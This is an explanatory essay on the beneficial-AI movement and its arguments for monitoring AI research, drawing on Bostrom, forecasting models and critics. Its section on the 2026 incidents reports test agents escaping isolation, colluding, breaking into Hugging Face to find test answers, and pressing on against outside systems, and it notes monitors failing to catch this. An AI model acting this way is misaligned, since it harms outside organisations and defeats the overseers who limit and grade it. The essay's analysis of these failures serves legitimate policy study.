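# The beneficial-AI movement's case for monitoring AI research

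## The beneficial-AI movement and what it wants monitored

The beneficial-AI movement is a loose alliance of scientists, philosophers and campaigners who think that machines could surpass human intelligence this century, and that this will turn out well for people only if researchers do deliberate safety work first. The physicist Max Tegmark gave the movement its name. It took shape around 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind most of the movement's open letters. The movement first wanted money for research, but by 2025 its best-known members wanted governments to ban one kind of AI. Many of them also want someone to monitor AI research, as governments already monitor nuclear physics and work on dangerous pathogens.

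Monitoring here means gathering information about AI research, the people and companies doing it, and the computers it uses, without yet forbidding anything. A government might learn that a company has begun to train an unusually large model, but monitoring alone would not require the company to do anything about it. Restrictions are rules, and they range from mild ones such as licensing, which lets a company go ahead once it has permission, to severe ones such as a ban, which stops everybody. Plenty of people would accept a register of large training runs but oppose a ban. However, nobody can enforce a licence or a ban without knowing who is training what, and an agency that already keeps a register needs only one more rule to turn it into a licensing system. Critics therefore have some reason to see a proposed register as a step towards a ban.

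### Tegmark's three camps

Tegmark described the movement in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about where AI might lead. The title comes from his stages of life. Bacteria are Life 1.0, since evolution fixes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn new skills, such as a language or a trade, but can't redesign their bodies much. Life 3.0 would design both its hardware and its software. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which leaves out feelings and consciousness. Superintelligence now usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. AI could reach that level quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself, the improved version is better at making improvements, and so on. I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, had this idea in 1965.

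Tegmark divides opinion about this prospect into three camps, which Life Club's *Life 3.0 Summary and Review* briefly describes. Digital utopians regard artificial life as a natural and desirable next step in evolution. Techno-skeptics don't expect it any time soon. The beneficial-AI movement, to which Tegmark belongs, agrees with the utopians that it could come this century, but not that it will go well by default.

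Tegmark argues that a machine could harm people without hating them. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric dam might flood an anthill because it was in the way, without any ill will towards ants. He writes that the beneficial-AI movement wants to keep humanity out of the ants' position.

Accelerationists, the heirs of the utopians, hold that AI will save lives and that people therefore owe it to future generations to speed up the research. According to an essay in Prospect, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", accused people who worry about things like "tech ethics" and "risk management" of a nihilistic wish for more suffering and death.

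### The letters of 2015

On the first weekend of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, and on 12 January it published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. More than 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The letter was four paragraphs long, with twelve pages of research questions attached. These covered whether engineers built a system correctly, whether it was the right system to build, whether it is secure, and whether anyone can still fix it if they built it wrong.

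Tegmark circulated the text hoping to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the danger was giving the field a bad name. That is probably why the text was so mild. The signers asked their colleagues to study certain problems, but did not ask anyone to stop work, apply for a permit or report to an authority.

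A second letter, that July, was tougher and much narrower. More than a thousand AI researchers, along with Musk and Hawking, called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human in control. In *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, Blum describes the letter as a political tactic to lobby the United Nations.

### The Luddite Award

On 21 December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst anti-technology idea. They included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against "killer robots", states that had banned red-light cameras, and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels. ITIF (2015) wrote that modern Luddites do more harm with bad ideas than Ned Ludd's followers did by smashing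 mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. It argued that living standards rise when a society takes risks with new technology, and worried that frightened voters and politicians take fewer risks.

Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied to ITIF on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They first argued that ITIF's use of "Luddite" would also cover Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computer science and control theory, who had both warned about superhuman machines. It would also cover Bill Gates and Musk, whose company had landed a rocket a few days earlier. They then wrote that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research", a statement people have held the movement to ever since. They wanted the research to continue, and thought it could do so only if AI kept benefiting people.

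ITIF thought that a ban on autonomous weapons would hurt both the AI field and national security. Russell and Tegmark compared the AI researchers who supported such a ban to the biologists and chemists who had backed the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Biology and chemistry flourished afterwards, and American security did not suffer, a point Richard Nixon had stressed when he proposed the Biological Weapons Convention.

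ITIF had also dismissed long-term safety research, saying that superhuman AI was indisputably "a long, long way off". Russell and Tegmark replied that researchers did dispute this, with estimates ranging from never to fairly soon, and that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, which was a reason to start early. They also warned that if nobody found the answers, a local loss of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", could destroy public confidence and slow AI research.

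ITIF (2016) announced in January that voters had still put the alarmists first, with 27 percent. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites and called them pioneers, but said that they had "demonized" AI when the country should be accelerating it. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* recalled that the previous year's top award had gone to the state governments that stopped Tesla, which Musk runs, from selling cars directly to customers.

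ITIF's one testable prediction was about money, and it failed. In 2015, Russell and Tegmark could already point to record investment, including a billion dollars for the newly founded OpenAI. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest stock-market launch ever. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which does not seem to have deterred them.

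Russell and Tegmark described the 2015 letters correctly, but the movement later asked for a slowdown, which supports Atkinson's suspicion about its aims. The comparison with biological weapons is also weaker than it first appears. A biologist can give up weapons and keep nearly all of biology, but superintelligence is, by the movement's own account, what the leading AI companies are racing to build, so a ban on it would restrict work at the center of the field. The weapons bans show that a science can thrive under a narrow prohibition, but they are little evidence of how it would fare under a broad one.

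### Asilomar, the pause and the prohibition

In January 2017 more than 100 researchers and thinkers in economics, law, ethics and philosophy met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles. About 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and about 3,900 other people signed them. The signers included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

Under the first principle, AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". For *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) asked several experts about this goal. Russell complained that AI researchers still disowned responsibility for how people used their products, and said that no civil engineer could get away with designing a bridge and leaving someone else to worry about whether it stayed up. The philosopher Patrick Lin liked the goal but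 wanted a definition, since "beneficial" means different things to different people and hardly anything benefits everybody. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics programme for the engineers' association IEEE, liked the word for that same reason, because it forces people to say who benefits. None of them settled what "beneficial" means. A code of professional ethics may not need a definition, but the question becomes more pressing once an authority has to judge whether research meets the standard.

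The tone changed six years later, in March 2023, when the institute published a letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The signers also wanted governments to track highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that Musk had signed and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a subject, went much further, writing in *Time* that stopping the danger might require destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. That same year the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI, in order to establish that experts agreed about the risk.

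The October 2025 statement calls for an indefinite prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed when the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. Polling published alongside the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the signers had given no details of how a moratorium would work, and that a working one would be hard to design. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. That seems a fair defence of a petition, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty of designing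 a moratorium that works.

Tegmark himself had argued in *Life 3.0* that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad renunciation of technology, because any group that kept a transformative technology while others gave it up would gradually gain the wealth and power to take over. That view is compatible with supporting the 2025 statement, since superintelligence is a single technology and the prohibition is conditional. But a country that kept developing superintelligence could still gain an advantage over those that stopped, so a country that stops needs some way to know that the others have stopped too.

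### Who belongs now

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and safety researchers had counted it an ally for most of its history. The signers' main complaint is that Anthropic is racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, even though it warns that such AI could escape human control.

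Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' charges against Anthropic. They say the company pitched self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, removed its unilateral pause commitments from its safety policy in February 2026, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful AI development can succeed commercially and gets its rivals to compete on safety.

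Not everyone who signed the statement belongs to the beneficial-AI movement. Tegmark signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, founder of the accelerationist movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, a philosopher known for attacking the ideas from which much of AI safety grew. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything". They share a distrust of one company's power. What the movement's leaders added to the statement is a better guide to its own demands. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop its drive for self-improving AI immediately and to push for laws that bind its competitors as well. In the same release, Tegmark accused the company of wearing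 "two faces". Eleven years earlier, he had co-written that the movement did not want to slow AI research down.

Academics such as Russell and Tegmark gave the movement its arguments and much of its standing. Most of the public campaigning now comes from PauseAI and ControlAI, whose leaders signed the statement on Anthropic, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt the AI race. On the day of the share launch, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's offices and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

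The position of AI company staff is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories of the call for prohibition, but none of those companies' leaders. The only chief executive on its list was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI. Yet by late July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had signed a milder letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of AI development, which may include slowing it.

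Many of these employees share the campaigners' fears but draw the opposite practical conclusion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said publicly that his colleagues understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). As he described it, they believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so the best chance is for them to win. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a position between these views, arguing that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what is needed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach might be enough if solving the safety problem mostly takes competence and care, but that the prospects are grim whoever leads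 if it takes much more.

### A small world with a lot of influence

Some critics think the movement's origins weaken its case. Leonardo Impett, reviewing Tegmark's book for New Left Review, says the book has more detail on the structure of the Milky Way than on how machine-learning systems work. He places the movement in a tradition of popularising physicists, joined by some wealthy industrialists, and denies that it grew naturally among worried engineers in AI laboratories. This history is roughly right, although Russell and the founders of DeepMind were there in January 2015. It no longer describes the movement in 2026, when many company engineers sign letters. Nor does the soundness of a physicist's argument about AI depend on who funds it.

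The sociological criticism is more useful. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They saw a risk of monoculture, in which everyone reads the same people and makes the same mistakes, and noted that this small group had a lot of influence over policy. Much of the community came out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the community's ideas to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and treats AI ethics research as a separate tradition that shares terms with safety research but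 has different motives.

This matters for monitoring, though it doesn't make the movement's fears false. Somebody has to decide which research counts as dangerous, and if all the experts come from one circle, the inspectors will share its blind spots.

### What there is to watch

The movement has several fears, and each calls for monitoring something different. The simplest is misuse, where a person or group uses AI to do harm. Tegmark's example is a cheap drone that needs only a target's photo and address. Monitoring for misuse means tracking who has access to which models. A second fear is loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Inspectors would then have to monitor the developers themselves, however well-meaning they are. Another fear is rivalry between states. Each government has a reason to skip precautions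 because it fears that another will develop advanced AI first, so governments would have to monitor each other.

Most monitoring proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies make these models with enormous amounts of calculation, or compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed for 100 days would do a little under 10^26. Because chips differ in computing capacity, analysts count hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

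Ideas are harder to monitor than chips, which are physical objects and fairly easy to count. This is a problem because of algorithmic progress, in which better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. A rule based on compute that covers every dangerous model this year may miss an equally dangerous one later.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems work to improve AI, could speed up AI progress and is already under way to some degree. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share launch that its model Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code. Such work also takes place through internal deployment, a company's use of a model within the company, which often begins before the public knows the model exists. A regulator who waits for the product launch may therefore step in after the riskiest use has begun.

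Between rivals, information alone is not enough, since each side can lie about what it is doing. Verification is the name for methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. (In the research agenda of January 2015 the same word meant something else, an engineer's check that a system had been built right.)

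## The argument for watching AI research

The case for monitoring AI research comes down to five premises:

1. Some AI research could lead to catastrophe.
2. The danger can arise during development, before a company releases anything.
3. Outsiders cannot predict or see the danger unaided.
4. Competing developers will not reveal enough by themselves.
5. Watching early costs less than reacting late.

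Therefore somebody should monitor AI research.

No single author puts the argument quite this way. Its parts come from a philosopher's thought experiment, policy research and, by 2026, people inside the AI companies. As written, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because anyone who makes the argument is also assuming that governments or companies would act on what they learned.

### Bostrom's urn

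Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful. They also can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

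His main example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Before long any inventive science student could have destroyed a city, and out of billions of people a few hundred would have done it.

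Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which is roughly the world's present one, has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. They also have no reliable way to solve global problems together when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, and while many people pursue their own interests, a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

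He distinguishes four ways for this to happen:

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | The glass-and-battery bomb |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do it | Nuclear weapons in a world where whoever strikes first survives |
| 2b | A great many people each have an incentive to do a little harm, and it adds up | A much worse version of global warming |
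| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people who cooperate and mean well cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom mentions AI only in passing, as a possible source of type 2a vulnerability, but the beneficial-AI movement's fears fit his types fairly well. A model that helped any malcontent start a pandemic would create a type 1 vulnerability. A race in which every developer cuts corners because a rival might finish first would be type 2a. Losing control of a system that everybody had thought safe would be type 0.

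Real accidents can mix these types. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and rightly concluded that it would not. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Luckily, the mistake was in the later calculation. Bostrom thinks that if the earlier one had shown a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Jacob Coxon described his former colleagues at Anthropic in similar terms.

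The urn makes it plausible that some research could lead to catastrophe, but does not show how likely that is. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The urn is also a crude model, because if the colour of every ball came as a complete surprise, nobody would learn anything by watching the people who draw them. The case for monitoring therefore depends on a modified urn that Bostrom suggests, in which a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, so that people can hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

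His most drastic remedy, constant surveillance of whole populations, goes far beyond watching AI companies. His milder suggestion for biology is closer to what the movement wants. A few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine that makes it.

### Automated research and oversight

Automated AI research is a more specific reason to worry about AI, and to expect trouble before release. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that it could speed up progress so much that people could no longer oversee it. Some of the group work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which would be subject to the extra scrutiny they are asking for.

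The mechanism is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, with AI systems doing the research. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. At that rate, expert-level systems could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way and assume that such systems would cost no more to run than today's.

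More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. The model that economists use for this is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, then E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, or in other words when their ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

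Historical data on three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. At that speed, if a legislature needed a year to pass a safety law, AI would advance as much in that year as it now does in ten years.

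These figures are very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90 percent credible interval for r extends below 1, where progress would gradually fade. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, which probably makes software look more productive than it was. The model leaves out some obvious bottlenecks, such as the compute needed for experiments and the months a long training run takes. Planning around the 17 months would be a mistake, but the evidence doesn't rule out an acceleration.

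Chan and colleagues expect oversight to suffer for several reasons. People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice problems, and over time they lose the expertise to do so. They could ask AI systems to watch other AI systems, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could also pass its flaws on to the successors it helps to build. All of this could happen inside a company even if it has no product on sale.

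### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off so the test would show the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, acting on computers for long periods without a person directing each step. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, began to cooperate, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the roughly 1,200 agents taking the test already had the answers they needed, but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade them.

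The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. During training in May and June, it and other research models had begun to communicate without permission and to reach the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI first admitted its part, described three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, and encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. Anthropic added a fourth case in a longer assessment on 9 September. Each time, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

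In July, Anthropic treated these cases as closer to operational mistakes because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers took the worst case, involving a model called Claude Mythos 5, and reran it from various points with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

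These cases are good evidence that models can cause trouble before release. All of them happened in tests the companies ran for their own purposes, and two of the models involved were for internal use only. The cases are much weaker evidence that AI research could end in catastrophe. The models were trying to complete their assigned tasks, however badly they went about it, and Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI called its case a "warning shot", which seems about right.

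### What outsiders can see

Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made the standard case for official monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They pointed out that facial recognition and "deepfake" video had caught governments by surprise, although researchers had been working on such technologies for more than a decade. Governments routinely measure inflation and road traffic, but they learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow.

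Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI repeatedly to detect changes. Some of these measurements would cover products already in use. In 2018, for example, a project called Gender Shades found that commercial facial-recognition systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and the next year NIST, the American standards institute, tested more than a hundred such systems. They wanted governments to run such tests continuously instead of relying on occasional audits. They also wanted governments to follow research papers, scores on standard tests, and where companies were using large amounts of compute, as an early warning of who was about to build a powerful system.

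They predicted that if governments did none of this, companies would take advantage and release harmful products. The gap between what companies and governments knew would widen until some unpleasant surprise led to hurried lawmaking. Companies would also pay for measurements that suited them.

However, they did not think AI was hard to observe, because much of the field published its work openly and some of its progress followed regular trends. In a footnote they ruled out privileged access to company secrets and said governments should look at what an ordinary customer could get. So the main problem in 2021 was that governments weren't looking. By 2026 the position had changed, and the prediction of a widening gap had held up well. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, write in their paper on automated research that year that much of the important data exists only inside the companies,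 and they suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report it.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outsider can miss. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and worked out that an autonomous AI system was behind it, but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the model was its own (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The public could not have known that the research model existed, let alone that it had been misbehaving for weeks. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns of the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

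But people inside the companies missed things too. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, and the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not realise what it meant. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Its first search covered about 141,000 test-run records and missed the fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. When it tested new automated monitors on the old records, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

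If a company's own staff can overlook signs of a problem, a visiting inspector can too, so access alone is not enough. The better argument for outside monitoring is that inspectors would have different incentives from the staff, and could compare several companies and notice that what each saw as a one-off fault was part of a pattern.

Nobody predicts AI progress very well. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found the forecasting methods immature. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors directed and checked it.) In one large survey, the median expert's date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey a year earlier had put it at 2060. Forecasters also have hardly any settled predictions to check their accuracy against.

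### What companies reveal

AI companies have fairly obvious reasons to withhold information. Sarma and colleagues discuss this for figures on how much AI research is now done by AI. A laboratory that published such figures alone might help its competitors, attract regulators and damage its reputation, so each would prefer the others to go first. Outsiders could try to infer the figures from indirect signs, but this would be far less reliable.

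The companies' record in 2026 is better than this reasoning suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long, embarrassing accounts of what had happened. Anthropic released the full transcript of its worst case and gave the evaluation group METR wide access for at least eight weeks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over six days. OpenAI removed some material from their report, but the investigators did not think anything important to their conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

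Still, OpenAI spoke up five days after Hugging Face had told the public about the break-in, so its disclosure is poor evidence of what a company would do if no victim had noticed. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Even after the August reports, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed everything. The companies also chose their investigators and agreed on the terms with them.

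Anthropic's fourth case took place in January, but the company didn't find it until August, so even an honest company could not have disclosed it for those seven months. Voluntary disclosure depends on a company searching its own records thoroughly, and Anthropic searched this thoroughly only after a rival's scandal. The premise that developers won't reveal enough on their own seems right. It rests more on their incentives than on any proven cover-up, although a successful cover-up would not be on the record.

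### Early or late

Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is plain before acting, and uses the Cold War as his example. Both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could start at any moment, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved them trillions of dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up the institutions that carry it out. The time between a danger becoming obvious and protection having to be in place could be very short, or even negative if people keep denying the danger until it is too late.

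Barnett adds that some steps in AI are nearly impossible to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, but can run the finished model on a few. The model is a file that anybody with access can copy, and training normally leaves many copies on many machines. Even if a company obeyed a government's order to delete a dangerous model, the government couldn't prove to a rival state that no copy survived. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is therefore much easier than containing the model afterwards. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can say exactly where the point of no return lies. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the AI race, but his argument about copying doesn't depend on that position.

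Acting early has a drawback that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. An agency that started too soon might spend years measuring the wrong thing, though that would do less harm than a mistaken ban. Whittlestone and Clark recommend starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a decision an official has to make. They warn that otherwise a government may end up with a measurement office that nobody in power listens to.

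A simple formula brings these considerations together. Monitoring is worth its cost when

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe without monitoring, e is the share of that risk which monitoring averts, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of monitoring. The numbers that follow are illustrations and not estimates. Suppose that all 8 billion people now alive are at stake and that e is 5 percent. If p is 1 percent, monitoring saves 0.01 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 4 million lives in expectation. If p is one in a million, it saves 400.

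Suppose the monitoring costs $10 billion. That is $2,500 per life in the first case, which would be very cheap, and $25 million in the second, about twice what American regulators will usually spend to save a life. At $10 million a life, the programme breaks even when p is about 1 in 400,000. So a person can think the movement's fears are very unlikely to come true and still have reason to pay for monitoring.

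The value of e deserves as much attention as the much-debated p. An estimate of 5 percent could come from assuming that inspectors have an even chance of spotting the danger, of convincing a government, and of doing so in time, and that the government's response then works in two cases out of five. Each of these guesses could easily be too generous. If e were 0.005 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be only 4,000, even with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The value of e could also be negative, if useless inspections reassured everybody or drove the riskiest work into secret laboratories. And C would be much larger than the inspectors' salaries if monitoring led to restrictions that delayed useful AI.

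The one-in-a-million case is also suspect because almost any invented probability will justify some spending when the possible loss is big enough. By the same reasoning, governments should guard against endless far-fetched disasters. People insure their houses against risks smaller than 1 percent, so the case for monitoring is much stronger if p is near 1 percent, but many sceptics deny that anyone can know whether it is.

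### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known version of the sceptics' case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a method is invented, people have to build useful products from it and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and armies to be just as slow with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give everybody time to adapt.

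They also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. Even a very clever system can cause a catastrophe only if it has power over things that matter, and people can refuse to give it that power. A system that badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They also think that published estimates of p, the probability of an AI catastrophe, have no sound basis and should not guide policy, which would mean that nobody can assign p a value.

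The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for AI companies. A laboratory that uses its new model for its own research doesn't have to wait for cautious customers and can start using it the same day. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that AI takes over, because it is nearly all digital, its results are easy to measure, and the companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Consistent with this, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

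The Hugging Face incident also challenges the claim that people decide how much power AI gets. OpenAI's agents obtained internet access and administrator rights over the company's machines, though OpenAI had given them neither. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure, and that the usual remedy is better security. Both readings fit the facts, but the incident does show that being able to refuse AI more power isn't enough when people haven't noticed AI gaining it.

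Sceptics of the idea that danger arises during development say that harm depends on how somebody uses a model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model writing a persuasive email. The model has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the best defences are outside it, in spam filters and web browsers. This is a good argument about misuse, and a reason not to expect too much from inspecting laboratories. But it doesn't apply to a model that breaks into another company's systems while its developers are still testing it.

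Some sceptics also think that outsiders can see enough. People in AI talk unusually freely about their work, and Hugging Face did catch the intruder. Any acceleration in research would also show up in products and prices. But if Chan and colleagues are even roughly right about the speed, those signs would appear late. Their own doubts about the acceleration, which give the sceptics some of their best arguments, partly concern data that the companies hold, such as how they divide their spending between researchers and compute. If the companies had to publish those figures, an outsider who thinks the acceleration unlikely could be proved right sooner.

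Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose monitoring. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a goal and to track how people use AI and how it fails. They object to drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is coming, such as keeping powerful models in very few hands, which they think would leave society more fragile. Requiring companies to report future break-ins would be consistent with their essay.

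## Reviewing research plans and papers

The oldest proposals for monitoring AI research copy a practice scientists already know, in which someone reviews a research plan before the work begins or a paper before it is published. Most would let reviewers set conditions or refuse approval, so they combine monitoring with restriction.

### Boards and a treaty

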